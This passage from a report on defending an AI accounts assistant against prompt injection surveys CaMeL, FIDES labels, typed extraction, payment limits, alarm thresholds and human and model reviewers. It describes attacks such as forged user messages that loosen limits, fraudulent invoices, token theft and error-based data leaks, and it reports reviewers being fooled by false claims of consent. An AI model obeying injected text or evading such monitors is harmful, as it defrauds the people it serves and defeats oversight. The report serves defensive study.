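An attacker may also be able to loosen limits that the agent learns from its inbox. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacks, the attacking model forged a message from the user and dated it after an earlier restriction, so that the user seemed to have changed their mind. Such a message cannot change a spending limit stored in the payment software.

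Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests, as a rule of thumb, choosing limits on the assumption that an attacker or a model's mistake can trigger anything the agent can do for its user. On GitHub, 19 of the 43 attacks were attempts to steal secrets such as access tokens, and they would have gained nothing from an agent that had none. Nakibly and Babo point out that an agent that sorts issues needs permission to read and label them, but not to change code.

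For the accounts assistant, a limit of $3,000 per payment would cut the loss from a successful attack from $50,000 to $3,000. A missed attack would then cost about 300 times as much as a $10 phone call, instead of 5,000 times. The company would also need a monthly limit for each payee, or a fraudster could split a large invoice into many small ones.

Limits have a drawback, because genuine invoices above $3,000 must take a slower route. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that boundaries can become so detailed that the agent loses much of its usefulness.

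Letting a model write the limits for each task saves effort but seems to weaken them. *CapLite* (2026) compared defences on agents built from small models. DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent, which rely on rules or plans written by the model, completed 35% to 41% of tasks under attack but let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks respectively. CapLite, which avoids model-written rules, let none through and completed about 29% of tasks.

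### Turning untrusted text into restricted data

Some tasks require an agent to act on what an outsider wrote. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides such a task between two agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text and passes facts to a privileged agent. Only the privileged agent can choose actions, and it never reads the text.

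The quarantined agent may pass on only four types of data: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a set the designers fixed in advance. A sentence such as "send the invoices to this address" doesn't fit any of these types, so it can't reach the privileged agent. The designers also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

If the task needs free text, such as a description for a calendar entry, the quarantined agent stores it in a sealed variable. The privileged agent can insert the variable's contents into the calendar without reading them.

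Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent reduces each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance.
- A scheduling agent reduces the other person's emails to a list of proposed time slots.
- A bug-fixing agent reduces a bug report to a category, an estimate of difficulty and the locations of suspicious code.

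| Agent | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The design hardly reduced performance where the agent needed only a few numbers or dates. The bug-fixing agent made about a third fewer successful repairs, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of the written explanation in a bug report. They also needed considerable testing to choose that agent's data fields.

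The zeros apply only to attacks that inject a new instruction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still supply false data of a permitted type, for instance by posting fake reviews that mislead the shopping agent.

The accounts assistant would have the same problem. A bank account number is a whole number, so a fraudster's would pass the type check. The designer could instead make the quarantined agent choose a supplier from the register. The amount would still come from the invoice, so the payment software would have to check it against an order or an approval.

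### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from changing an agent's sequence of steps. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. An interpreter runs the program and passes outside text to a quarantined model that can't call tools. The interpreter also tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

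Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices. The program might extract the supplier and amount from each invoice, look up the supplier's account in the register and make the payment. An email asking for staff home addresses can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it. A false invoice can still contain the wrong amount or supplier, so the company needs a policy that limits which values may reach the payment tool.

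The best-known results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare CaMeL's published figures with their own run of an undefended agent in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, both using GPT-4o. They couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so some of the difference between the two agents may come from the test conditions.

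| | Undefended | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |

CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent when both were under attack, so it reduces task completion mainly when there is no attack. This matters for an accounts assistant, because nearly all its work is free of attacks.

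Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, which uses a model to remove suspicious content from tool replies, also stopped every attack and completed 74% of tasks when no attack was present. That looks like a better trade-off, but they warn that the benchmark's attacks are weak. The filter has to recognise each new attack, whereas CaMeL fixes its plan before any attack arrives.

Tests from 2026 mostly confirm that CaMeL gives strong protection but reduces performance on ordinary tasks and is expensive to run. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks adapted to each defence, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models. Rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker get past CaMeL as long as the policies are correct. On the small models tested in *CapLite*, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935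 attacks, and CapLite completed as many tasks as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost.

In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the defence CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let one attack succeed and PromptArmor three. The difference in completed tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

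*INFUSE* (2026) borrowed only CaMeL's central idea and got a worse result. It tested a gate on shell commands, with a policy based solely on the user's request, and the attack success rate stayed about the same. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptation of CaMeL. A fixed policy probably helps little if it allows a command broad enough for an attacker to use.

The performance loss from using CaMeL may shrink over time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, predicts that newer models will lose less because they are better at planning and writing code. Other weaknesses don't depend on the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers demonstrated two ways to leak information from it indirectly. One deliberately triggers an error, so that the program's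 failure reveals something about the data.

### Labels that follow the data

A third design lets the agent plan as it goes but tracks where everything it reads came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents one version, called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, such as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of people who may read it. Software outside the model combines the labels and checks them before each action.

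Labels are combined cautiously, so a result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result.

In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another, from Marco, asks about them. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco may read the second. Only Alex may read both, so the agent can't send Marco a reply without further permission. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the reply could go out automatically. The rule prevents innocent leaks as well as attacks.

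For the accounts assistant, the March invoices could be labeled with a list of permitted readers that includes Lena Hart at her registered address. The software would then let the assistant send the file to her but not anywhere else. The label works only if the list is accurate, so this design also needs the register.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, injections worked against every agent they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent using the same model under the same kind of enforcement.

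Once a basic agent has read a single outside email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and the policy may block it from acting. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email's text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can then forward an attachment without reading it.

Hiding the text is enough for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, in which the same steps work whatever the text contains. If the steps depend on the contents, as with a request to complete today's to-do list, the agent has to inspect the variable. FIDES can then query a quarantined model that answers in a restricted format, much as Jacob and colleagues do.

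Labels applied cautiously tend to spread until they block too much. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels become useless. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call, so the software can drop the labels of the others. In its main AgentDojo test, it removed more unnecessary labels than six of the seven methods compared and let no attack through. But the estimate can be wrong, so this method loses some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

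Labels can also disappear, because FIDES erases them when a run ends (*MemLineage*, 2026). Suppose the assistant reads a fraudulent email on Monday and saves a supplier's "new" account number in its memory. On Friday it may read the number back without the label that marked it as untrusted. MemLineage attaches the label to the stored entry so that the label survives across sessions.

Companies can already try this approach. Microsoft released FIDES on May 20, 2026, as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has experimental support, though not yet for all tools. To connect a new set of tools through Microsoft's open-source gateway, a developer must describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels through it, and choose or write a policy.

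Running costs also rise. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured CaMeL and FIDES on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Both increased the amount of text the models wrote by a much larger percentage than the amount they read.

### When an attacker has a compromised account

All these designs assume that the attacker can't produce the proof. Suppose one of the 10 attackers has stolen the finance director's login for the approvals system as well as the mailbox password. The attacker approves a payment to a fraudulent supplier already on the register, and the request passes every check.

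| | No compromised account | One compromised account |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 10 | 9 |
| Attacks let through | 0 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests held | 100 | 100 |
| Precision | 9.1% | 8.3% |

Precision barely changes, although the company may have lost $50,000. Staff who judge the system by the requests it holds probably wouldn't notice the attack, because it is among the 9,901 requests they never check. A detector that reads the text and the approval can't catch the attack if both look exactly like the director's normal work.

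Attackers may also compromise more accounts, because stealing one becomes more worthwhile once unproven requests stop working. If five of the 10 attackers succeed, half the attacks get through.

The company can make a single stolen account less useful by requiring a separate login for approvals, so that an email password isn't enough, and a second person's approval for large payments or new payees. An attacker would then need to control two accounts at once, or control one and have a colleague approve the request without checking it.

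Labels don't solve this problem by themselves. Microsoft's label scheme for GitHub treats files and issues from private repositories as trusted, which is reasonable until someone steals a member's account. Similarly, if the accounts assistant treated all mail from the director's mailbox as trusted, it would also trust mail from a thief who had taken over that mailbox.

### True approvals that arrive by email

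Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent from outside text also isolates it from true statements. If a refund was approved but the only evidence is a sentence in the employee's email, an isolated assistant will ignore that sentence and the employee won't get the refund.

The theorem about indistinguishable situations no longer applies when the assistant has a trusted way to check a request. If the head of department also records the approval, the assistant can treat the email as a reason to look for the record. The policy gate in Shayoni and colleagues' test worked this way, and it allowed the approved changes that a blanket block stopped.

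However, creating the records takes staff time. If recording an approval takes one minute, recording 9,900 a month takes 165 hours. The company could reduce this with standing approvals, for example by approving a supplier's regular monthly invoice once a year. But a standing approval also covers a false invoice for the usual amount, and a stolen account is more useful to a thief if it can create standing approvals.

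Verification also changes how people work. A head of department who used to approve refunds in a corridor must now log in to approve them, and an employee whose manager forgets has to wait. Some of the 100 legitimate requests held each month are held because someone forgot. The objection therefore holds only when isolation is used without a record that staff actually keep.

### Tasks that resist redesign

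Some tasks depend on outside text that no earlier record can replace. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents may legitimately need to follow external documentation. A setup guide, for example, is useful because it contains commands the user doesn't already know. The company could approve particular publishers, but it would then be trusting every command in their guides, including any that an attacker had added.

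*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives a smaller example, in which a user asks the agent to check an email and create a calendar entry if the sender is proposing a meeting. The agent can't do this unless the email's content determines its action. CaMeL asks the user to endorse the action, so security again depends on a person whom an attacker can deceive. The paper says the deepest open problem in the field is the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be made secure.

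Typed extraction handles part of this group. It works for the meeting request because a date and time are most of what the calendar needs, and a false entry does limited harm. It works less well for bug reports, where the explanation matters, and it wouldn't help much with a supplier's letter disputing a contract.

Controls on actions also don't prevent harm that comes from text alone. If a forged email makes the assistant report that a supplier has agreed to a refund, an employee who believes the summary may then make the mistake that the controls would have blocked. CaMeL's stated goals exclude this kind of attack.

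First contact is also hard to verify, because a new supplier, customer or auditor has no entry in any register and the company may have no independent way to reach them. Someone has to decide whether to believe them before there is a record to check. The assistant can help by gathering company registrations, contracts and references, although a fraudster can prepare some of these too.

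## Deciding what to do with an alarm

When the detector flags a request, the company can block it, ask the user, send it to a reviewer, delay it or let the assistant continue with fewer permissions. The choice affects how much harm each false alarm does, and therefore where the company should set the threshold.

### What each response costs

The table gives invented figures for the accounts assistant, with $50,000 at stake in each attack. The last column shows the thresholds that the cost-based formula gives for the 10,010 requests for data or money. There are 1,000 legitimate requests for every attack, so the minimum likelihood ratio that justifies a response is 1,000 times the cost of the response, divided by the loss it prevents.

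| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss prevented if it is true | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | $200 | $50,000 | 4 |
| Ask the user to approve it | $1 | $7,500 | 0.13 |
| Have a reviewer call the supplier | $10 | $47,500 | 0.21 |
| Hold it for a day | $3 | $15,000 | 0.20 |
| Allow payments only up to $3,000 | $5 | $47,000 | 0.11 |

Blocking stops every flagged attack, but it leaves genuine suppliers unpaid until someone corrects the mistake. Asking the user stops few attacks under the table's assumption that users catch only 15% of them. Holding a request helps only if new information arrives in the meantime, such as a warning from the bank.

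A response that is easy to reverse justifies a lower threshold. Suppose the detector has a d′ of 3 and normally distributed scores with equal spreads. If the company blocks flagged requests, the best threshold catches 85% of attacks and blocks about 250 legitimate requests a month. Together, those blocks and the missed attacks cost about $125,000. If the company calls suppliers instead, the best threshold catches 98% of attacks and triggers about 1,630 unnecessary calls, and the total cost falls to about $52,000. If the company switched to calls without lowering the threshold, the total would be about $99,000.

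The company can also use more than one response. On these figures, calling is better than doing nothing once the probability of an attack exceeds about 1 in 4,750, and blocking is better than calling only when that probability exceeds about 7%.

False alarms do the least harm when an agent can finish its task another way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. A blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another route, so a false alarm leads to "a single retry". OpenAI's Codex works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which the reviewer rejected 7 of 720 actions. The agent found safer alternatives to four of them and asked the user about the other three.

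Retries also give a hijacked agent more chances, so Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The accounts assistant would gain less from retrying, because a genuine invoice has only one correct payee.

### Waiting for more evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, published by INFORMS, considers how long to wait before acting on an alarm. Because hackers are rare, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

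*The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) derives an optimal waiting time policy, which is difficult to apply in many situations, and a simpler "myopic" policy. The myopic policy minimises the expected cost of the current period, while the optimal one also counts future periods. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than two kinds of policy often used in practice, the Bayes policy and m-strike policies (which act after a set number of alarms).

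A simplified case shows how counting alarms can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a detector flags unusual activity in the finance director's mailbox. Locking the mailbox costs $1,000 if nobody has broken in, and leaving it open for another day costs $5,000 if a thief is using it. If *q* is the probability of a thief, a myopic policy, which considers only these immediate costs, locks the mailbox when *q* × $5,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × $1,000, or when *q* is above one in six.

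Suppose the alarm increases *q* to only 5%, so the company waits. The detector sounds an alarm on 60% of days when a thief is present and on 10% of other days. Another alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a thief by 6, and a day without one multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or 0.44.

| What happens next | Probability of a thief | Myopic policy | Two-strike policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm the next day | 24% | Lock | Lock |
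| Two quiet days, then an alarm | 6% | Wait | Lock |
| Two quiet days | 1% | Wait | Wait |

The two-strike policy ignores the quiet days, which are evidence that the director is still the only user. But the calculation assumes that a thief behaves the same way every day, and a patient thief could stay quiet until the company relaxed.

Waiting is safer when the company can hold the action itself. A thief with an open mailbox can do damage during the wait, but a thief whose payment is on hold gains nothing. The drawback is that honest suppliers whose payments are held get paid later. Data files also need to be held, because nobody can reliably recall them once they are sent.

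### What a second check adds

If two checks both raise an alarm, their joint likelihood ratio is the probability of both alarms under an attack, divided by the probability of both for a legitimate request. It splits into two factors:

joint ratio = [P(A | attack) / P(A | legitimate)] × [P(B | A, attack) / P(B | A, legitimate)]

Here A is an alarm from the first check and B is an alarm from the second. The factor on the right depends on how the second check behaves on requests the first has already flagged. It equals B's own likelihood ratio if the checks err independently both among attacks and among legitimate requests. Otherwise, multiplying the two published ratios gives the wrong answer, usually an overconfident one.

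Suppose the assistant's detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 10% of look-alike requests. The company adds another check and acts only if both raise an alarm:

| Second check | Attacks flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector with the same rates and nearly the same errors | 8.8 | 950 | 0.9% |
| Detector with the same rates and independent errors | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
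| Call to the supplier's number on file | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |

In the second row, the added detector also flags 98% of the attacks the first detector caught and 95% of its false alarms. It therefore multiplies the joint ratio by 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, although its own ratio is 9. The call exposes 95% of attacks and fails to confirm 1% of genuine requests, for a ratio of 95. Its errors are largely independent of the detector's, because a fraudster's wording doesn't affect what the real supplier says on the phone.

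Models from different vendors don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By a standard approximation, *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

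The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, but the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of 11 models of both kinds was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% that the three leading models reached by themselves. An independent check therefore has to be reasonably accurate to be worth adding.

Prompt injection detectors may have the same problem on the attacks that matter most. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) found that detectors made different mistakes overall, but their misses were most concentrated in a category of hidden, tricky attacks.

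Reading the same text twice can still help if the first reading was hasty. Claude Code's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about anything it flagged, using the same evidence. According to Anthropic, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the hit rate on real unauthorised actions fell from about 93% to 83%. The second stage thus kept 89% of the hits and 5% of the false alarms, a likelihood ratio of about 19. A second reading can't help when an attack and a genuine request are identical, as with the two emails about Lena Hart.

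A company can instead act when any one of its checks raises an alarm. This catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven jailbreak defences. When each ran separately, the worst refused 39% of benign prompts, and 60% were refused by at least one of the seven. When all seven ran together, they refused 83%, more than the 81% expected if their errors were independent, because the defences interfered with one another. A company should therefore measure the false alarm rate of the whole system it intends to run.

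### Reviewers and rare attacks

People who check alarms have their own hit rates and false alarm rates, and they miss more targets when targets are rare, an effect that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

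Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of cases in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

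The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be chance. These rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, and a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. In the clinic, the radiologists seem to have needed more evidence before reporting a cancer, and they may also have been somewhat worse at recognising one. The two settings differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

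In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found the effect in simulated office email. Each participant handled 300 emails, and attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. The researchers warn that as software filters out more attacks, people get worse at spotting the rest.

That warning applies to filters that remove attacks before a person sees them. A reviewer who sees only flagged messages depends on the detector's precision, and with fewer false alarms, attacks make up a larger share of the review queue. The table compares the two detectors from earlier, which each catch 9 attacks a month. It assumes 20 working days a month, ten minutes per alarm and six hours of checking per reviewer per day.

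| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms a day | 500 | 50 |
| Hours of checking a day | 83 | 8.4 |
| Reviewers needed | 14 | 2 |
| Alarms per real attack | 1,112 | 112 |

At the higher rate, fewer than 0.1% of the alarms are attacks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the company's reviewers caught 27% of the attacks that reached them, the whole process would catch 24% of attacks, compared with 90% for the detector alone. A reviewer who calls the supplier every time should do much better than one who relies on reading, but staff with 500 alarms a day may start skipping calls.

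Some misses may come from boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, periodically asked 60 people doing a search task whether they were thinking about it. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare.

Adding known targets can help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered extra targets through a search task and told people after each one where it was. Participants found more of the real targets, mainly when the added ones resembled them, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Airports in many countries already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags to monitor screeners. An accounts department could insert fake invoices with a changed account number, as long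 as its payment software can't pay them. Crude phishing emails would probably do little to prepare staff for convincing invoices.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore showed 1,053 paid testers one prompt each for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. The automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

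The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment, so d′ can't be calculated for either.

The results show how little a person might add as a second check. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. They would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

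In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those 7. When a model handled the actions it judged safe and referred the rest, people approved 46%.

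A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't establish the cause.

In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action rejected 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were unwanted, which may explain part of the difference, although the tasks and participants also differed.

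Poor prompts add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information. A prompt from the accounts assistant should therefore show the payee, the amount and any difference from the supplier's record, and should appear only when the user's answer could change what happens.

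### Using a language model as the reviewer

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but they still make mistakes. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's classifier comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A false claim of approval in an accounts inbox could cause the same mistake.

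Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked a later version of the classifier. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, which helped lower the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections and 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its authority. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. People approve requests readily, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct denials.

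A model's decision can also depend on how an agent presents its work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all the user's criteria or violated one, and the models could always see customer reviews that revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the explanation of how an assistant had reached its recommendation, from none to a detailed list of checks.

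| Account shown | Errors rejected | Correct work rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed checks | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed checks with a claim of extra verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The detailed account lowered the models' criterion for rejecting work, so they rejected more correct work. It did not make them more gullible. The models caught nearly every error, so the estimates of d′ are based on very few misses, but the rise in false alarms is clear. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the evidence of an error were hidden.

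The models varied widely. One rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most elaborate account, while the rejection rates of two Claude models changed much less. The first model was about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence scores would not help a company find the model's mistakes.

Some of the false alarms occurred because the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described. Adding that label cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models when they saw the most detailed account. Even with the label, more detailed accounts made those models reject more correct work.

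Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of the detailed account on 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. It prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the same rates in the accounts inbox, where legitimate requests outnumber attacks by 1,000 to 1, a miss would have to do about 15,000 times as much harm.

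A reviewer for the accounts assistant should therefore receive the invoice and the supplier's record, each clearly labelled, but not the assistant's account of how careful it was. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for a different reason, to prevent the agent from persuading the classifier to approve something dangerous.

### Records for resetting the threshold

The threshold depends on estimates that go out of date, so the company should keep records that let it recalculate them. For each request, it should record:

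- the detector's version, score and threshold, and the information the detector received
- the response, who or what decided on it, and how long it took
- whether the request turned out to be genuine, and how the company found out
- any loss, late fee or other cost

Trębacz and colleagues monitor approval and rejection rates, delays, user overrides and frequently flagged commands. None of these usual operating figures directly reveals a missed attack, because a wrongly approved action looks like any other approval. If nobody investigates a blocked action, the company also never learns whether the alarm was real.

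To look for missed attacks, the company needs to check some requests that raised no alarm. With a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, the assistant's detector passes about 9,000 requests a month, including one attack on average. For $1,800 a month, the company could check by phone 100 of the 1,000 requests that scored closest to the threshold and 80 of the other 8,000. When it estimates the base rate, it would count each attack found close to the threshold as 10 and each one found among the rest as 100.

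This sample would probably find at most one or two attacks a year if the detector worked as expected. It is mainly useful for revealing a serious failure. If attackers got 50 requests a month past the detector, and half scored close to the threshold, the calls would find two or three attacks a month in that group alone.

Staff will discover other missed attacks when a supplier asks why nobody has paid an invoice. They should trace each attack to the original message and correct that message's record. They should also label the fake invoices used to test reviewers, or those will inflate the base rate. Agreement between two detectors can't replace this work, because both may have missed the same attacks.

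When the company changes its detector, it can run the stored requests through the new version and use the scores to set a new threshold. It should also recalculate the threshold when the base rate or the costs change. If attacks rise from 10 to 20 a month and nothing else changes, the likelihood ratio needed to justify each response halves.
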